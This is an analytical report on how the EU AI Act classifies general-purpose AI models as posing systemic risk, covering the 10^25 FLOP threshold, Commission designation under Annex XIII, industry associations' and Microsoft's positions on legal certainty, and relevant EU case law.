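# Industry positions on legal certainty in the EU's designation of systemic-risk AI models

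## How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers must generally prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have many more duties.

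Industry groups have objected to parts of this arrangement, often citing legal certainty, the principle of EU law that those bound by a rule must be able to foresee how it applies to them. Three associations matter most here. DIGITALEUROPE represents the digital technology industry, and its members include large companies and national trade associations. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US-based group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. BusinessEurope's members are national business federations, such as Germany's BDI and France's MEDEF, so it represents firms in every sector, most of which use AI rather than train large models.

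### Two routes into the class

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model can become a systemic-risk model in two ways.

One way a model can be classified as posing systemic risk is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". These are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP). A floating point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number used to train a model.

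The other way is designation. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can decide that a particular model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Designation can cover models below the threshold, which is largely its purpose. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provides for individual decisions to complement the threshold.

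A provider can calculate its model's training compute before training starts, but it cannot work out in the same way what the Commission will conclude from a list of criteria. Raising the 10^25 threshold would therefore address the complaint that it is too low but do little about the complaint that the Commission has too much discretion. If anything, a higher threshold would leave more models that could be covered only through designation.

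The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block), and industry demands to raise it rely on this power. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every change made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, and shows none in Article 51 or in Article 52, which governs the procedure.

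In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give its non-binding interpretation of the rules, the European Commission explains that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve. The compute threshold, however, is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. A model just over it may therefore be presumed to have high-impact capabilities even though it is well behind the most advanced models, and its provider then has to rebut the presumption.

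### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission considers a designation, it must take into account seven criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of Annex XIII, lists them as follows:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set;
- (c) the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
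- (d) the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Only one of the seven criteria, (f), has a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute, which automatically puts a model in the class when it crosses 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10,000 business users settles only one of the seven criteria, and the recital calls for an "overall assessment" of them all.

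The annex assigns no weights to its criteria. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, which gives developers of AI agents some guidance. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act. Its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, has studied how some of the criteria might work in practice. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six reports by the centre from October 2025, on subjects including compute thresholds and reach.

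### The procedure, step by step

The process in *Article 52* begins when a provider notifies the European Commission. The provider must do so within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission's guidelines ask providers to estimate training compute before the main training run and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider arrived at it. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

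When it notifies the Commission, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as architecture, training techniques and expected tool use. Safety measures do not support the argument at this stage, because the Commission considers a mitigated risk to be one that still needs managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first show the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider has a right to be heard. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end once the provider learns of the decision, but the Commission can still designate the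 same model later under Annex XIII.

Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, describes the grounds for rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary, with broad leeway for the Commission in deciding which models count as the most advanced. That description seems fair, and it means that the Commission has discretion over models above the threshold as well as those below it.

Designation can start with the Commission or the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which reproduces part of a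 2025 implementing regulation. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, then has two weeks to handle a complete alert and must either launch measures or close it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

A second kind of designation applies to providers that should have notified the European Commission but did not. It differs from an Annex XIII designation mostly in timing. The extra duties after an Annex XIII designation begin when the provider learns of the decision, whereas after a failure to notify, under the Commission's guidelines, they apply from the moment the model met the condition. The provider may also face a fine for failing to notify.

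A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

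### What the label costs

The extra duties are the same by either route. According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or by other adequate means. Open-source providers are otherwise exempt from some documentation duties, but these exemptions do not extend to systemic-risk models.

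A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the power to designate.

### A model below the line

Suppose a company trains a language model with 8×10^24 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb (six FLOP per parameter per token, or word fragment, of training text), the model could have 100 billion parameters and be trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Twelve thousand businesses, all established in the EU, have registered to use it.

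The presumption based on compute does not apply to a model with a reported estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP, which is 80% of the 10^25 threshold. But the permitted error is 30%, so the true figure could be 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also treat everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model, so the provider has to keep counting compute, and slightly more than 2×10^24 FLOP of further training would take the model over the threshold.

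On a literal reading of Article 52, a provider arguably also has to test whether its model has high-impact capabilities, because the duty to notify attaches to having those capabilities and the compute figure merely creates a presumption of them. The European Commission reads the law more narrowly. According to two footnotes in its guidelines, only two things trigger notification until a delegated act adds others: crossing 10^25 FLOP, or modifying a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to become its new provider. The Commission's answers to frequently asked questions state more directly that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify or to meet the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated their model.

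So in practice the company need not assess its own model for this purpose. Some doubt remains because the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means. But only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has committed to basing enforcement on the guidelines, so the company's legal risk looks small.

The Commission could still designate the model. Its 12,000 business users are enough for the presumption of reach under (f). If 3,000 of them were established outside the EU, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still consider the model's reach. In either case, the Commission would also have to consider the other criteria on the list. Better training methods can bring a model close to the frontier with less compute. If benchmarks placed this model there, the case for designation would be strong.

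The Act does not clearly settle whether a popular model with mediocre capabilities can be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", which suggests that reach alone could be enough, and the recital supports this reading. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks.

### Two other compute figures

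Many industry complaints about compute concern other numbers, which are easy to confuse with 10^25.

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose AI model at all? | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines |
| Does a company that modifies a model become a provider? | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Commission guidelines |
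| Does the law presume systemic risk? | More than 10^25 FLOP | AI Act, Article 51(2) |

The Commission set the figure for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP in its draft guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge reports, and raised it to 10^23 in the final version. That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and reaching it brings only the basic duties. The figure is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not a general-purpose model if it can do nothing else well.

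The test for modifiers can produce odd results. A company that fine-tunes the model in the example would become a provider after using about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission's guidelines substitute a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. That threshold is about 80 times lower, and the only difference is what the original provider chose to disclose. If the Commission had designated the original model, the substitute would be a third of 10^25, but a modifier that crossed it would also take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now.

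### Whether the Commission has used the power

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but nothing on its own pages shows that it had designated one below the threshold by early December 2026. Its page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control over models, but mentions no qualified alert. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, Commission officials describe technical dialogue with providers as their first tool and refer to no designation. Neither page refers to the list required by Article 52, which would show whether the Commission had designated such a model.

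Designations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, are sometimes confused with those under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine". That decision concerns ChatGPT as a service with many users and does not affect the status of any model under the AI Act.

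The little enforcement so far appears to focus on the largest developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The largest developers train the most advanced models, and the Commission hardly needs the criteria in Annex XIII to decide that those models pose systemic risk.

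## What associations and companies said about the threshold and the designation power

Seven associations and Microsoft published documents between 2023 and 2026 that bear on the threshold and the designation power. Five of the eight criticised training compute as a measure of what a model can do or of the risk it poses. Only Microsoft proposed a threshold higher than 10^25 FLOP. In these documents, none of the eight objected to the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, though a business group could argue that nobody can foresee which models the Commission will designate.

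### BusinessEurope's objection to the term

BusinessEurope objected to the idea of systemic risk before the Act became law. In *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (29 November 2023), the federation complained that proposals on general-purpose models had emerged abruptly and with little consultation. It called "systemic risk" a problematic new notion because the draft already used "risk", "serious risk" and "significant risk". To avoid legal confusion, it wanted the Act's terms to match those of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU law under which authorities check products on sale.

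The federation also wanted safety requirements to depend on how and where people use an AI system. This objection is more basic than any complaint about compute, because it leaves little room for a class of models defined by their capabilities, wherever the threshold lies. BusinessEurope did not discuss a compute figure or who should decide which models belong in the class. It also did not speak for all its members, since Italy's Confindustria had found no common position among its own members on the issues in the paper.

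The legislators kept the term and defined it. Their definition does not make clear whether a popular but mediocre model can qualify, so BusinessEurope was right to expect some confusion, although it gave a different reason.

### Is compute a good measure?

The Commission invited comments on its draft guidelines in a month-long consultation that began on 22 April 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the AI Office's preliminary view was that compute only roughly reflects a model's generality and capabilities, but that no other metric yet offered as much legal certainty. Under the draft, a model that could generate text or images would normally count as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, unless evidence showed that its functions were narrower. The final guidelines raised this figure,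 but Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, still advises companies to assess each model individually.

The draft figure was a thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold. Several of the responses that criticise "the compute threshold" are about this lower figure.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents banks and other financial firms. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), AFME answered "No" when asked whether compute was the best metric for generality and capabilities, but accepted 10^22 FLOP as a reasonable threshold for the time being. It worried that changes in hardware and software would make compute less informative, and suggested also considering a model's architecture and the range of tasks it can perform.

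AFME complained that companies can estimate compute but cannot always measure it precisely, and that many providers do not disclose it. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore struggle to work out its own legal position. AFME still accepted compute as the best way to measure the size of a modification, but argued that a bank should not become a provider merely by using 3×10^21 FLOP, the draft's figure for modifications, to adapt a model to a narrow task. It did not discuss the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its most relevant remark was that companies modifying systemic-risk models have to rely on the original provider's classification.

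The Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies, was harsher, calling the approach "in essence, an arbitrary threshold" both for classifying general-purpose models and for deciding when a provider's obligations apply (BSA, 2025). The AI Office had admitted that it would need to update its approach as technology developed. BSA saw this as a further problem, since companies cannot easily plan around a threshold that changes. It wanted a qualitative test based on whether a model's core capabilities pose a significant risk.

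BSA said, for example, that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as one that develops a large model with broad capabilities. The draft already partly addressed this concern, because evidence of narrow functionality could rebut the presumption. Like AFME, BSA was addressing the general-purpose and modification thresholds, and its announcement of the submission does not mention the 10^25 threshold.

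DIGITALEUROPE made a milder version of the argument in a footnote in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), published on 4 June. The association describes training compute as "a useful first filter" but not "a durable standalone metric", and wants regulators to assess generality, functional breadth and the context of the risk as well. This footnote, too, concerns the threshold for identifying general-purpose models. The reasoning would apply equally well to the 10^25 threshold, but DIGITALEUROPE does not apply it there.

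Elsewhere in the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE relies on compute thresholds for one of its own proposals. It wants general-purpose models already on the market to be exempt from most of the rules until someone modifies them beyond the compute-based thresholds in the guidelines, at which point they would count as new models.

BDI, the German industry federation, directly criticised the systemic-risk threshold in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (15 July 2025), objecting to "arbitrary thresholds" that come "without clear criteria for assessing the actual risk" (BDI, 2025). It proposed more flexible thresholds that reflect actual risk not covered by other laws. It did not explain how to measure actual risk or suggest another figure, so it is unclear whether BDI thinks 10^25 is too low or rejects any fixed number.

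BDI also wrongly attributes thresholds based on compute, user numbers and scale of deployment to Article 51(2), which contains only the compute threshold. User numbers appear in Annex XIII, among the criteria for designation. In its executive summary, BDI suggests revising the systemic-risk thresholds to improve the Code of Practice, but a voluntary code cannot change a threshold set in the Act.

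Counting associations may overstate the number of independent opinions. BDI's passages on product regulation match DIGITALEUROPE's June paper almost word for word. BDI's passage on the systemic-risk thresholds differs from that paper, so the mistake about Article 51(2) seems to be BDI's own.

ACT | The App Association, an association of small app developers, said little about the threshold or the designation power. Its *Comments of ACT* (2025) responded to the guidelines consultation but mostly discussed the third draft of the Code of Practice. ACT gave no compute figure. It found the term "effective compute" ambiguous and wanted the Commission to define or remove it. Researchers generally use the term for compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a more efficient training run counts for more. ACT did have a reason to care where the lines fall. It argued that, after the rapid rise of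 the AI developer DeepSeek, small companies could not assume they would never become providers.

### Microsoft's answer

The most detailed position is in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register (SG2506230035). The register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent the document to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025. The submission answers a question from the European Commission's consultation, so Microsoft probably wrote it for the Commission first.

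Microsoft considers capability evaluations the best metric because they directly test what compute can only indicate. But it does not think the law can fully rely on them yet, because models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard approach. For now, Microsoft accepts that compute "could help establish important legal certainty". It prefers compute to the other numerical proxies because the volume of training data is a poor indicator of the data's quality, and the amount invested in training is an even less direct measure of capability.

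Microsoft also describes problems with measuring compute. There is no standard method for counting it, so the company wants providers to be able to rely on robust estimates. It would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model produces), arguing that developers rarely use all of that material and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep.

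What Microsoft wants for the present is a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. Its example comes from the third draft of the Code of Practice, which would have spared providers from repeating some safety work on "safely derived models". These are modified versions of a systemic-risk model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the modified model had to score no higher than the original on all state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft thought that a majority of the relevant categories should be enough. It suggested six:

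- general reasoning;
- science and mathematics;
- spatial understanding;
- reasoning over long inputs;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

A majority of the six categories is four, so a modified model could outperform the original at autonomy and software engineering and still pass, even though those two seem especially relevant to risk. The draft's other conditions might still exclude such a model, since they ruled out modifications that could reasonably be expected to increase general capabilities. A larger limitation is that the test only compares a modified model with the original. It cannot show whether an entirely new model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and Microsoft does not propose a score that would.

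### The proposal of 10^26 FLOP

Microsoft was much more specific about the threshold, arguing that 10^25 FLOP is too blunt and covers models less capable than those the legislators meant to cover. It asked the Commission to raise the figure to 10^26 FLOP by delegated act, ideally before the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. That timing was ambitious, because Microsoft sent the paper to Berlin only 40 days before that date, and Parliament and the Council must have a chance to block such an act.

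With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, providers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission or rebut a presumption of systemic risk. The extra duties would apply to these models only if the Commission designated them. Microsoft does not explain why the threshold should be ten times higher rather than, say, three times. It does not name any models that the current threshold wrongly covers or compare their capabilities.

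A related demand concerned modified models. In one scenario in the draft guidelines, the combined compute for the original model and the modification could take a model past 10^25 FLOP. If the original took 9.95×10^24 FLOP, a small company that used another 6×10^22, about 0.6% of the original, could become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Microsoft pointed out that the company might not know how much compute the original took, and that the rule could discourage small modifications made for safety.

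This criticism seems fair. The draft also had a more demanding test for anyone modifying a model already classed as systemic-risk. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that this test was a third of 10^25 FLOP and that the AI Office knew of no existing modification that would meet it. The small company in the example would be safe under the one-third rule in the final guidelines.

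By the following spring, Microsoft was not the only one that wanted the threshold changed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by MLex on 9 April, reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The article describes the figure as a product of 2023 technology and reports that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to an update, and the Digital Omnibus on AI left the threshold unchanged in July.

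The strength of the case for raising the threshold depends on what the class is for. If it is meant for the few most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold has to rise from time to time. But if the concern is large-scale harm, the release of a better model does not make existing ones less dangerous, so even a class of several dozen models could be about right. The number of models above the threshold does not by itself settle whether to raise it, although it does affect how many notifications and rebuttals the AI Office has to handle.

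### What they said about the Commission's discretion

Microsoft and AFME both use the word "designation", but neither is referring to the Commission's power to designate an individual model below the threshold. Microsoft refers to the compute threshold for "designation" of systemic-risk models, meaning the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. AFME is concerned about compute as the sole basis for a "GPAI designation", meaning classification as a general-purpose model.

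BDI's mistake about Article 51(2) brings it slightly closer, because user numbers are among the Annex XIII criteria. But BDI wanted more flexible thresholds and did not ask for limits on what the Commission may decide.

Some associations did complain about official discretion elsewhere in the system. CCIA Europe has done so at greatest length, although not at first. In CCIA Europe's *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), published in June, the association appealed repeatedly to legal certainty and asked for a postponement, but discussed neither compute nor designation. Ten months later it responded to a draft regulation on how the Commission would evaluate models and conduct proceedings that can end in fines. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) contains several objections of this kind:

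- The Commission would have "broad discretion" over redactions before other parties see a case file, which might include source code.
- It could reopen closed proceedings at any time, creating what CCIA Europe calls "a permanent state of legal uncertainty".
- It could order interim measures against providers of models, which CCIA Europe argues the Act allows only for AI systems.

CCIA Europe also mentions that the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. It accepts that role but objects to the Commission choosing evaluators from the same panel. The draft regulation did not cover designation, so CCIA Europe had little reason to raise the subject.

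DIGITALEUROPE was concerned that the AI Office is open to political influence because it writes guidance, interprets the rules and enforces them while remaining part of the Commission. The association wanted an independent office with wider powers. That might make designations more impartial, but it would not make them easier to predict, since the criteria would stay the same.

ACT came closest to a complaint about unpredictability, but its objections were to the draft Code. The Code sets out which risks providers should assess once their models are in the systemic-risk class, and does not determine which models the Commission puts there. Under the draft, small companies that could not meet the standards for model evaluations would have to agree an alternative with the AI Office, and ACT feared that these case-by-case negotiations would be "unpredictable or opaque". It also worried that the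 draft's vague descriptions of risks could lead to even minimally autonomous models being "unfairly labeled as systemic risks".

| Body | Date | View of compute | Figure addressed | Complaint about discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusinessEurope | November 2023 | None given | None | None |
| AFME | May 2025 | Unreliable on its own | 10^22 and 3×10^21 | None |
| BSA | May 2025 | Arbitrary | General-purpose and modification thresholds | None |
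| ACT | May 2025 | "Effective compute" is unclear | None | Negotiations under the draft Code |
| DIGITALEUROPE | June 2025 | Useful first filter | General-purpose threshold | AI Office's lack of independence |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | Acceptable for now | 10^25, to become 10^26 | None |
| BDI | July 2025 | Arbitrary | Systemic-risk threshold, no number given | None |
| CCIA Europe | June 2025 and April 2026 | None given | None | Evaluations and proceedings |

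The silence on designation is probably due in part to the Commission's consultation questions, since none of the eight that AFME answered was about designation. The guidelines could set the figures for general-purpose models and for modifications, but could not remove a power that the Act gives the Commission. AFME, BSA and ACT also represent many companies that build on other firms' models, and those companies had more to fear from accidentally becoming providers than from a designation.

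This explanation works less well for DIGITALEUROPE and BDI, whose papers proposed changes to the Act itself. DIGITALEUROPE asked for the deletion of several official powers, including the Commission's power to adopt technical specifications when standards are late and its access to source code. It left designation off that list, which suggests that designation was a low priority for it in June 2025, two months before the Commission could designate any model. DIGITALEUROPE may still have had concerns about the power, and both it and CCIA Europe may have said more about designation in the guidelines consultation.

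It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or Mistral, the French model developer, have taken positions on designation. Google and Meta belong to CCIA Europe, but the association's silence is weak evidence of what either company thinks. Microsoft neither endorsed designation nor objected to it. Its silence is more notable because it warned that a compute threshold can overlook "substantial performance gains" achieved with relatively little compute, and designation exists largely to deal with such models.

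## The argument from legal certainty and the replies to it

None of the seven associations, nor Microsoft, set out a legal-certainty argument against designation. It is easy enough to build one, though, partly from what they said about other rules. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. A provider needs to know before it releases a model which duties will apply. Evaluations, adversarial testing and security are cheapest to plan before release, and some of the work is impossible afterwards.
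2. Below 10^25 FLOP a provider cannot know this, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative under open criteria.
3. The uncertainty leads companies to invest less in the EU, or to release their models there late or not at all.
4. The EU should therefore narrow the Commission's discretion, for example by giving the Annex XIII criteria fixed cut-offs.

AFME and BSA both raised the need to know in advance, but they were discussing the thresholds for general-purpose and modified models. Microsoft's warning about small safety fixes was a narrow version of the deterrence claim. The claim that Annex XIII makes designation unforeseeable and the demand to narrow the Commission's power to designate are both reconstructions of the industry argument.

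### What a provider can know before release

A provider that releases a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP knows on the day of release that it has the basic duties. An Annex XIII designation applies only going forward, so the Commission cannot fine the provider for not meeting the systemic-risk duties before the decision. The provider does not know whether the Commission will add duties later, but companies in most regulated industries face some uncertainty of that kind.

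The worry is more serious for a provider that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once others have copied the weights, the provider cannot protect them against theft or withdraw them. A designation six months after release might therefore impose duties that the provider can no longer fully meet. CCIA Europe raised a similar problem with emergency orders against models, which it thought could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

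No redrafting of the criteria would remove all of the uncertainty. Two of the seven, business reach and registered end-users, depend on how well the model sells, so a provider could apply them before release only by forecasting its own sales.

### How open the criteria are

The Commission's power to designate models is limited, chiefly because it is tied to the most advanced models. A developer can compare its model's benchmark results with those of the leading models, and if its model is far behind, designation on grounds of capability is unlikely. Designation also becomes less likely over time unless the developer updates the model, because the leading models keep improving.

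The Commission must also take the listed criteria into account, and a provider can ask for reassessment after six months or go to court. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a case about online platforms, the General Court confirmed that a company challenging an individual decision may also challenge the general rule the decision is based on. A designated provider could therefore challenge both its designation and the provisions it is based on.

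However, reassessment and litigation correct mistakes after a decision and do little to help a company predict one. They can also be slow, and an AI model might be obsolete before they end. The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023, and the General Court ruled in November 2025, more than two and a half years later.

The better reply to these safeguards is that the criteria have no weights and, apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, no cut-offs. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, points out that it is unclear whether the Commission must apply all the criteria or may select among them. Carey also calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it describes advanced models by reference to the most advanced models. Carey understates the problem, however, by mistakenly giving a figure of one million registered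 end-users, when the annex sets no figure for end-users.

The claim that providers cannot foresee designation is partly right, but it applies to fewer providers than the argument suggests. A mediocre model with few users will probably not be designated, and the provider of a very efficient model that matches the leaders can guess that it is a candidate. Designation is harder to predict for models in between, such as a popular model with middling capabilities or a specialised one that is outstanding in biology and ordinary elsewhere. Their providers have no past decisions to learn from, since there is no known designation below the threshold so far.

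### What the EU courts require

Under EU law, discretion can be compatible with legal certainty. In *Hungary v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), Hungary challenged a regulation that lets the EU withhold money from member states over breaches of the rule of law, arguing, among other things, that it violated legal certainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. It held that the legislature may use an abstract concept, since it cannot foresee every case, and may give an authority discretion if the law defines clearly enough how far the power extends and how the authority should use it. Centro Machiavelli (2023), a conservative Italian think tank, summarises the reasoning similarly and objects that the Court disregarded the principle it was applying.

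Procedure also mattered. In the parallel case, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the Commission had to follow strict procedural requirements, including several consultations with the member state, and that the EU courts could review whether it had done so.

Annex XIII would probably pass this test. The Act limits the designation power to general-purpose AI models, names the criteria and specifies the consequences, and the test does not obviously require numerical weights. The procedure is a weaker point because Article 52 does not itself require a series of consultations before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, although the general right to be heard in EU law would still apply. A provider would likely do better to challenge a particular designation as badly reasoned than the annex as too vague.

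The courts apply legal certainty more strictly to penalties. Diaz Abad (2023), in *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law*, quotes the *Vaditrans* judgment of 2017, in which the Court of Justice required EU legislation to define offences and their penalties clearly. The Court described this requirement as a specific expression of legal certainty. Since breaches of the AI Act can lead to large fines, a provider might hope to rely on this stricter rule. But the rule would be hard to use against designation, because providers are not fined for failing to predict that they will be designated. It seems more relevant to the vagueness of the duties that follow designation.

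A power to designate models can satisfy the courts and still be too unpredictable for a company deciding whether to spend €100 million on a model. When industry associations ask for "legal certainty", they often seem to mean enough predictability to make such business decisions, which the legal principle does not guarantee.

### The comparison with very large platforms

The Digital Services Act uses a more mechanical system. The Commission must designate an online platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population. Once designated, the platform has extra duties to manage systemic risks. The regulation has no equivalent of Annex XIII for platforms below that figure.

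Even this rule led to litigation. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part counts as an online platform. The company put that part's audience at about 30 million, based on the value of those sellers' sales, while the Commission counted all 83 million of the site's users. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (3 September 2025), the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which users had seen the other sellers' products. The court also rejected the argument that the rules breached legal certainty.

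A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains the General Court's reasoning. Rules must be clear and precise, but they need not remove all doubt about their interpretation. The Digital Services Act lets a platform choose how to count its users, and the court held that this flexibility made the platform responsible for choosing a reliable method. The Commission never used its power to adopt a delegated act with a detailed method, but that did not make the rule unlawful either. Zalando said it would appeal and, Courthouse News reports, keep pressing for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions".

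The ruling is most relevant to the AI Act's compute threshold. Microsoft complained that there is no standard method for counting training compute, and Zalando lost with a very similar complaint about counting users. A provider that challenged the 10^25 FLOP threshold on that ground would probably lose too, especially as the Commission's guidelines accept estimates. The ruling is a poor guide to Annex XIII, because Zalando disputed how to count towards a known number, whereas a provider below 10^25 FLOP faces several criteria, most of which have no numerical threshold.

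The Amazon case contains the best support for the industry argument. When the Commission prepared the Digital Services Act, it considered qualitative criteria for platforms, such as their effect on society and the economy. According to the General Court, the Commission rejected these criteria because they would require case-by-case decisions, which could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. A few years later, the EU largely adopted this case-by-case approach for AI models below the compute threshold.

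Amazon argued that qualitative criteria would have been less restrictive than a numerical threshold that automatically covered its store, and it suggested a rebuttable presumption as another option. The General Court rejected case-by-case designation because nobody disputed that it would take more time and cost more. It did not decide whether such designation would have been too uncertain. Amazon was already above the threshold, so it had good reason to prefer an individual assessment. Companies below a threshold have good reason to want to keep it.

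There is also a reason for the two laws to differ. The number of users measures a platform's reach fairly directly, and much of the Digital Services Act is concerned with reach. Compute is a weaker proxy for what a model can do, so designating AI models by compute alone would be predictable but would miss some of the models the rules were meant to cover.

### Evidence that uncertainty deters investment

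The claim about investment needs evidence, but there is little where one might expect to find it. CCIA Europe's 2026 response gives no figures on lost investment or delayed releases, and neither does Carey, who is sympathetic to the complaint about uncertainty. A convincing study would check whether providers released models somewhat below 10^25 FLOP later in the EU than elsewhere. It would then have to separate fear of designation from other possible causes of delay, such as data protection and copyright law.

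Carey's figures give a rough idea of how large that group might be. About 25 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and 63 had reached the order of 10^24 FLOP by December 2024. The providers of those 63 models would be the natural ones to ask, although many of the models are probably now too far behind to interest the Commission.

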